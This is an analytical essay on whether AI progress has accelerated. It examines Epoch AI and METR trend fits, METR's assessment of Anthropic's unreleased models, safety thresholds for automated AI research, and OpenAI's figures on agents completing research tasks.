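A break in April 2024 would have come five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. That is too early for reasoning models, the most popular explanation, to have caused it. The blogger also observed that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. One commenter replied that developers may have begun using reinforcement learning for programming before they used it to train models to reason at length.

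The early date could also come from the shape of the line. The two halves of Epoch AI's line have to meet at the breakpoint, so the line cannot jump. If the real record jumped by *J* points at date *T* and also changed slope from *b*₁ to *b*₂, the best bent line would start to climb before the jump, at roughly:

*τ* = *T* − *J*/(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

Epoch AI's slopes differ by 7.1 points a year, or about three points over five months. A three-point jump in September 2024 would therefore be enough to move the fitted breakpoint back to April.

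### False alarms on invented data

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. In a typical trial they created 600 models spread over ten years, whose ability rose at a steady rate until 2027 and twice as fast after that. They also created 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder, and tested each model on a random quarter of them. Using only the resulting scores, they estimated the models' abilities, fitted a bent line to those of the best models and checked whether the slope had risen by more than a set factor.

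With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, provided all models had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also often detected accelerations that did not exist. When ability rose at a constant rate, the method detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that only a few record-setting models determine each slope, so one or two lucky results can make part of the line much steeper.

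A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a detection fairly weak evidence. Suppose the method catches every real doubling in the pace of progress. For someone who initially put the probability of a doubling at 50%, a detection raises it to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. If they started at 20%, it rises to only 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

The historical data did not meet the study's threshold for an acceleration, because the ratio was 1.95 and the threshold was 2. This is a technicality, since the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either slope. A more serious limitation is that the invented benchmarks became harder at a constant rate, while the real ones included the wave of new tests that arrived with reasoning models. The trial therefore cannot measure how often a change in the tests themselves would create a false break.

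### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The safest way to guard against overfitting is to test a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 report on whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

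| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a change of slope |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a bend, whichever has the lower BIC | One change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A steadily rising pace |
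| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite growth by the date *t*₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the records up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later scores. It then added the remaining records one at a time, repeating the fit and comparison each time. The main test was the typical error over the following six months, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance. A curve that matched the earlier scores closely by fitting noise would tend to miss the later ones.

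Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score, using either the best score so far or a straight line between successive records. The choice of data matters because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

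On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The piecewise fits of 2025 had given a ratio of just under two. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the piecewise fits compare two periods, while the reasoning split compares two kinds of model, and its non-reasoning group includes models released after September 2024.

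This is the best evidence so far that progress sped up in 2024. Still, hindsight influenced the choice of curves, even though the test used later data. Nobody would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, before any existed. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. For any single measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the report gives no precise growth rate.

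The three measures also overlap. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath and two other benchmarks that are also part of the ECI, so an improvement in mathematics alone would raise two of the three measures.

### WeirdML and the limits of the evidence for 2024

A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Its other explanation is that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI could not begin its prediction test until January 2025, four months after reasoning models became available, so the test had little chance of detecting a break when they arrived.

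Progress on WeirdML has been fast as well as steady. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into hours of human work and finds that horizons doubled every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's revised doubling time for models since 2023 is 4.3 months. Growth on WeirdML may have slowed. The horizon doubled about every 3.8 months until o1-preview, which reached 6.2 hours, and about every 6.5 months afterwards. These two rates depend heavily on the o1-preview estimate, which has an interval of 4.2 to 10.5 hours.

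The human times are also doubtful, because language models predicted them. The predictions were much higher than the benchmark creator's own estimates for three of the tasks, especially for the highest scores. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes the trend as more reliable than the hours, but if the predictions are most inflated for the highest scores, they also exaggerate the growth.

Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly tried to improve models in these fields, where programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a clear right answer, and none of the four measures shows what happened on those tasks. Results on WeirdML have improved at a steady pace, even though a program scores its tasks too. This suggests that automatic checking is not enough to produce an acceleration, at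 least if developers have not trained models for the conditions of the test.

These tests also can't show whether the faster pace will last. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis of METR's results, four curves fit the record equally well but give very different forecasts: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if it follows the straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if it follows the quadratic.

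*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits METR's data with a curve that has two successive bursts of growth and then levels off, and it predicts a plateau in the near future. Epoch AI's eight curves did not include one that levels off. The paper's curve matches past horizons better than METR's exponential does, but it has more adjustable parameters, and the paper describes the comparison as not rigorous.

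*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests a milder version of the same idea. Developers had been using far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and they rapidly closed the gap. Once the two were equal, growth would return to its old rate, and the temporary speed-up would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* also expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's original series ended in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note. But in its separate report of 20 November 2026, METR found that horizons on a new set of tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not returned to its old rate.

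### Tests of a change in 2018

Testing whether the pace changed in 2018 requires data from before and after that year. Most measures that cover a wide range of skills begin too late to provide the earlier data.

| Measure | Years covered | Change around 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish chess ratings | 1984–2023 | Slower growth afterwards |
| ASOTA index of benchmark records | 2009–2022 | Too few yearly points to tell |
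| Training compute of frontier models | 1950s onward | Slower growth afterwards |
| Size of notable models | 1952–2022 | Much faster growth afterwards |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 2012–2023 | Slightly faster at most |
| ImageNet error rate | 2010–2017 | Ends too early |
| METR time horizons | 2019 onward | Begins too late |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 onward, extended to December 2021 | Begins too late |
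| OpenAI's pretraining loss | GPT-3.5 (2022) onward | Begins too late |
| WeirdML index | 2023 onward | Begins too late |

Epoch AI's analysis of frontier training compute found the break closest to 2018, and it was a slowdown in growth. The 80% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

A change of pace is more likely to show up in algorithms, since researchers developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It tested the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as a possible breakpoint by letting the rate of algorithmic progress differ before and after it. Progress was faster after all five dates, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the others, including 2018.

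The result for 2017 is weaker than it looks because it was the largest of five differences, and the largest of several can be sizeable by chance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up in algorithmic progress. They also warn that their test could have missed a smaller speed-up, since they had little data from before 2017. They estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A single gain of this size could make progress after 2017 look faster even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

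The clearest change near 2018 is in model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, collected 238 notable models from 1952 to 2022. Size doubled every 39 months before 2018 and about every 4 months afterwards. Part of the faster growth came from a separate group of very large models, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020. Without that group, size still doubled every 8 months after 2018, about five times as fast as before.

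The size of AI models grew much faster after 2018, but this has little bearing on how fast AI improved. Villalobos and colleagues fitted separate lines to the periods before and after 2018, which describes the change but doesn't test whether another date would fit better. They also excluded one large language system from 2014 as an outlier. Language models accounted for much of the growth, while vision models grew more steadily. Villalobos and colleagues note that language models have many parameters relative to the computing power used to train them, so a shift of interest toward language could raise the average size without a matching rise in compute. Growth in frontier compute slowed at about the time that growth in model size sped up, so neither is a safe substitute for a measure of ability.

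No formal test has found that AI capability in general began to improve faster in 2018, but the existing data could not have revealed even a large change. Even with 17 record-setting models, Epoch AI could only date the 2024 break to a 17-month interval. METR's data include only three models from before 2023 and none from before 2019.

### METR's trend run back to 2010

One way around the missing data is to run a later trend backward and see whether it gives a sensible result. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019. If horizons had been doubling every seven months before then, there would have been 15.4 doublings in the previous nine years:

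2 seconds / 2^(108/7) ≈ 45 microseconds

No human task takes as little as 45 microseconds. People need about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and the seven-month trend, extended backward, reaches that value in early 2017. The trend therefore cannot have started much earlier, at least when measured in human working time.

The conclusion that progress was slower before 2019 depends on assuming that the systems of 2010 had a measurable horizon on METR's tasks. Even if that horizon was only a fifth of a second, it would have doubled just 3.3 times in nine years to reach two seconds by 2019, or once every 33 months. A longer horizon in 2010 would mean even slower growth. In either case, the seven-month doubling time after 2019 would be a large acceleration, although it could have begun at any time in those nine years.

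But the systems of 2010 may have had no measurable horizon. The shortest of METR's tasks take about a second, and the ability of a program that fails all of them could double many times without changing its score. The calculation also assumes one system that can attempt many kinds of software task, while the best programs of 2010 were specialists. Chess programs could already beat the world's best players in games that last for hours, so a horizon based on chess would have been above the top of METR's scale.

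METR's data cannot establish the pace of progress even in 2019 and 2020, because the starting point is uncertain. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, the largest version of GPT-2 has a horizon of 0.04 minutes (about 2.4 seconds), with an interval from almost zero to 8 seconds. GPT-3's horizon was 9 seconds, so the horizon may have grown many times over or hardly at all between the two models.

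## Benchmark results from unreleased models at Anthropic

Results from public models may not show a change of pace that began in the last few months, because AI companies finish and use their models before releasing them, and never release some at all. If a company releases every model two months after training it, the public record runs two months behind the internal one but shows the same rate of progress. But if the delay grows from two months to five over a year, that year's public record covers only nine months of internal progress, and the company seems to improve a quarter more slowly than it does.

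In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to results from its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

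thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept back a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. The data also included an unreleased model from 2022.

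### The measured speed-up

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies the old one was about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

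The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version gave a result near two.

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the project's staff believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

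Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure included data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The estimate rose as newer models were added, which could be because the speed-up was recent or still growing, or because the last few scores were too high by chance.

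### AI's share in the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but it calls this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Hiring may have been one of them. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it as a main factor.

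Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and don't yet leave whole projects to it. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because individual output is different from the company's overall pace.

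Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms are worth another factor of six, as Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues estimated. On a logarithmic scale, these contribute 1.61 and 1.79 a year, or 3.4 in total. To double the total to 6.8 without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute 5.2, which is 2.9 times their old contribution.

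Better algorithms require researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in output needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas become harder to find.

The result is close to what the staff reported, but other plausible assumptions would give very different answers. If labour had an exponent of one-third instead of one-half, the same gain would need 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before the allowance for harder ideas. Cotra's calculation shows that the polls and the benchmark trend can both be right, but not that AI caused the speed-up.

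### Redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

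Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

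Some defenders of the report see the redactions as a reason not to give criticism of the benchmark trend too much weight. Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

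METR's judgment is somewhat more persuasive because METR changed its mind after seeing the data. It had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Still, nobody outside the two organisations can test the argument. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with public benchmark results, but they have nothing similar to check the 80% against.

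### Too few models to fix the slope

The new slope is based on only about a year of models, and some of them are closely related. dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and infers that each pair came from the same pretraining. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, these unreleased models add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

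An earlier calculation by Anthropic shows how unstable a slope fitted to so few models can be. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model announced in April 2026, the company fitted separate slopes before and after each of three possible breakpoints. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarizes that part of the card, lists the results.

| Model at the breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
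|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint hardly changes the old slope but more than doubles the new one. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, only two months before Mythos Preview, so the last row depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. A pace of 67.4 points a year amounts to about 11 points in those two months, compared with fewer than 3 at the old pace. According to the card, Mythos Preview's score also has large error bars, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

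### A jump or a steeper slope

Such a large gain from one model may instead mean that Mythos Preview was a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* links the jump to leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of compute, the gain could be temporary, and later models would improve more slowly as compute returned to its trend.

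The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about METR's chart, according to Rodriguez. Ord argues that bigger training runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability, and that once the fit includes such a jump at Mythos, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay refitted the chart with a jump and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. The delay accounts for the time researchers need to put a new model to use.

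A jump and a steeper slope can look almost the same in one year of data. The table below gives the points gained since October 2025 in three hypothetical records, all of which had been rising 15 points a year before then. Any jump comes in April 2026. If a new model appeared every two months, a straight line fitted from October 2025 would rise about 1.9 times as fast as the old trend in all three.

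| Date | 11-point jump, old pace | 6-point jump, 1.4 times the old pace | No jump, 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| June 2026 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| October 2026 | 26 | 27 | 28.5 |
| April 2027 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 43 |
| October 2027 | 41 | 48 | 57 |

In June and October 2026, the three records differ by at most 3 points, about the error in a single score on Epoch AI's public index. By October 2027, the record without a jump is 9 points above the one with a small jump and 16 above the one with a large jump. New models from the Mythos tier would be the most useful evidence, because they would show the pace after the jump without another change in size.

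The unreleased models already provide some of this evidence. The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 kept rising too fast to be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. thezvi accepts that someone could argue for that explanation from the public models alone. dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump on its own, but finds that they fit a jump followed by a steeper slope quite well.

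A public result from the week after METR's report also suggests that progress has sped up. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, scoring 11.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5 had in June. Both models came out after Mythos Preview, so if they are of similar size, a jump in April cannot explain the difference. Over those five months, the old pace would have added about 6 points, 1.4 times that pace about 9, and 1.9 times about 12. However, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method between the two scores, and if the switch added three points, the gain would fit Ord's figure of 1.4 better than METR's 1.9.

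Although METR's finding about compute seems to be evidence against a jump from a larger training run, it may only mean that compute did not cause the steeper slope, which is how dprkay reads it. dprkay still finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, a smaller model. Since then the smaller models have been catching up. dprkay's trend line rises by 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29. At these rates the lines would soon cross, so either the smaller models must slow down or the larger ones must speed up. The smaller models may be improving faster because Anthropic trains them on the outputs of the larger ones, in which case part of their recent gain would be temporary.

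### Verifiable tasks

METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up, partly because AECI mainly covers verifiable tasks. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader ones. OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks are among the few company results on messier work.

The index may also miss real gains. METR says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where METR found little acceleration in test scores even as AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Tests of problems with known answers cannot measure that kind of progress. The index could therefore overstate or understate progress, and METR does not estimate by how much.

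### Anthropic's slow years and other companies

A ratio of 1.9 can come from a fast recent year or a slow earlier period. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and its comparison with other companies somewhat supports this. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

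nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a more specific explanation. The index's 2024 speed-up, nostalgebraist finds, was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then. They began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and the change is visible on the public index without any internal data. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not double its pace twice. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and its agents' help with research may have had little to do with it.

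This is a serious objection to the 80% estimate but a weak one to the measured speed-up, since nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's pace doubled. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. METR's reason for thinking that AI now sustains the faster pace is redacted, so outsiders can't compare the two explanations directly. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's measured speed-up, but ended up convinced.

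### What a doubling is measured against

The choice of baseline has practical consequences because companies have begun to tie safety measures to the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common threshold for AI that automates AI research. The procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks that trend, so the result depends heavily on the baseline.

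The table below compares a current pace of 28.5 points a year with three possible baselines, assuming that a point on AECI is worth about as much as a point on the public index.

| Baseline | Points a year | Current pace as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All companies' frontier, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic, before October 2025 | 15 | 1.9 |
| All companies' frontier, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 1.8 |

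Anthropic's current pace is far more than double the oldest baseline and just under double the other two. A baseline that moves with time can hide even a large acceleration. If a company's pace rose by 50% every year, it would never be double the previous year's pace, but after two years it would be 2.25 times the original.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline. As Cotra describes it, reaching the policy's threshold requires observed or expected progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. If a company had averaged 15 points a year but kept up 20 for one long stretch, it would reach the threshold at 40 points a year instead of 30. The policy also requires a judgment about when AI began to contribute much. If the baseline includes months when AI was already speeding up research, the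 measured ratio will be too low.

In August 2026 Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate just under two. METR used that version's figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. It later gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not show whether the speedup had reached 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

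Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has now crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

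## Progress on real work compared with progress on benchmarks

Companies base the pace of progress they report to regulators and investors mainly on tests, which differ from ordinary work. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. In late 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Epoch AI published figures on how well AI does their own staff's work. Of the three, only OpenAI has tracked such work month by month.

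### OpenAI's data on its own research tasks

OpenAI measures how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Its second report came out on 18 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
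|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

The success rates and task lengths are both estimates. OpenAI explained the method in its first report, in September. An AI agent classified the tasks, and OpenAI grouped them by how long a human would probably need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, dropped those the classifier was unsure about, and left out any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report extended the series with an updated method, so its figures should not be combined with those from September.

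OpenAI did not time people on these tasks, so the estimated lengths could be far too long or too short, although a constant error would not affect the growth rate. Tasks with a clear outcome are also probably more like benchmark tasks than the rest of a researcher's work is, so agents may do worse on the tasks that OpenAI left out.

Success also varied widely by kind of work. The second and fourth rows of the next table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures.

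| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building.

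With differences this large, the overall rate can rise just because researchers delegate different tasks, and OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the increase. From January to August, its researchers used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Suppose all tasks were either monitoring, with 79% success, or writing code for running models, with 25%. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to a third, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 43% without any improvement in the agents. To lift the rate from 25% to 46%, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to 39% of the tasks. A shift that large seems unlikely, so better agents probably account for most of the rise. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which may have made the tasks within each band harder and hidden some of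 the improvement.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction explains much of the apparent conflict between this claim and a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

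People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

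### The growth rate behind OpenAI's figures

The two bands allow a rough estimate of a time horizon on OpenAI's work, using the same kind of curve that METR fits to its tests. The bands' logarithmic midpoints are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In March the natural log of the odds of success was −1.21 in the shorter band and −1.90 in the longer one, a fall of 0.69 for one doubling of task length. A line through these points reaches zero, or 50% success, at about 51 minutes, and the October line reaches it at 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

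OpenAI's benchmark results imply a somewhat faster pace. Its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on the public index. About five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 16.4 points a year implies a doubling every 3.7 months, or 3.8-fold growth in seven months. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents improved on real work at about three-quarters of the pace on benchmarks. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's index includes the company's own tests and OpenAI's models score higher on it than on the public index, but there is no sign here that benchmark progress failed to carry over to real work.

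Measures of how much people use AI would give a far higher rate. Between May and October, the agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, doubling about every six weeks. This figure is a poor guide to the agents' ability, because researchers might run more agents at once because the agents have improved, because they cost less, or because colleagues do.

### Naam's comparison of real tasks with benchmark horizons

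In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that charts based on benchmarks badly misrepresent both the current ability of AI and its rate of growth. Agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

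Naam uses the capabilities index to project horizons of about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete more than 100-fold.

Part of this gap probably exists because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as specialists. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own researchers would take, dividing the gaps by ten leaves them at about threefold and fourfold. Naam knows of this difference but replies that the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold". The rest may be because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

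AI can perform worse on real work than on benchmarks and still improve equally fast on both. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months on both, real work is 18 months behind. Naam accepts that exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings. Todd had already drawn a similar conclusion from METR's results on messy tasks, and expects AI to master such work later rather than stall on it.

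Naam also claims that the gap widened from June to October, which is the only claim here about the pace of progress. That claim depends on OpenAI's data, because Google has published figures for just one period, and one period cannot show growth.

OpenAI's March and October rates offer a partial check, because the same two lines can be extended to 80% success. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

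| Assumption | Doubling time at 50% success | Doubling time at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| October rate for 4–8 hours is 32% instead of 35% | 4.7 months | 6 months |
| 15% of tasks were impossible in both months, and are left out | 4.1 months | 7 months |

The published success rates support Naam's estimate at the 80% level, where the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so the October line is flatter and reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. But both success rates are below 50%, so estimating the 80% horizon takes a long extrapolation, and changing one rate by three percentage points cuts the doubling time from 19 months to six. OpenAI's graph also covers other task lengths, which should make Naam's estimate steadier than this one.

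All six doubling times are longer than the 3.7 months that OpenAI's benchmark results imply, so the gap probably widened, though by how much is uncertain. At a 50% success rate, real work fell behind by a factor of at most about 1.4 in seven months, and a change in the mix of tasks could produce an error that large. At 80%, it may have fallen behind by a factor of three.

A security restriction at OpenAI may also have affected the four months that Naam examined. From 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run its new Astra model in higher-security environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. If researchers kept using older models for everyday tasks, that alone would have made success on those tasks lag behind the company's best benchmark scores.

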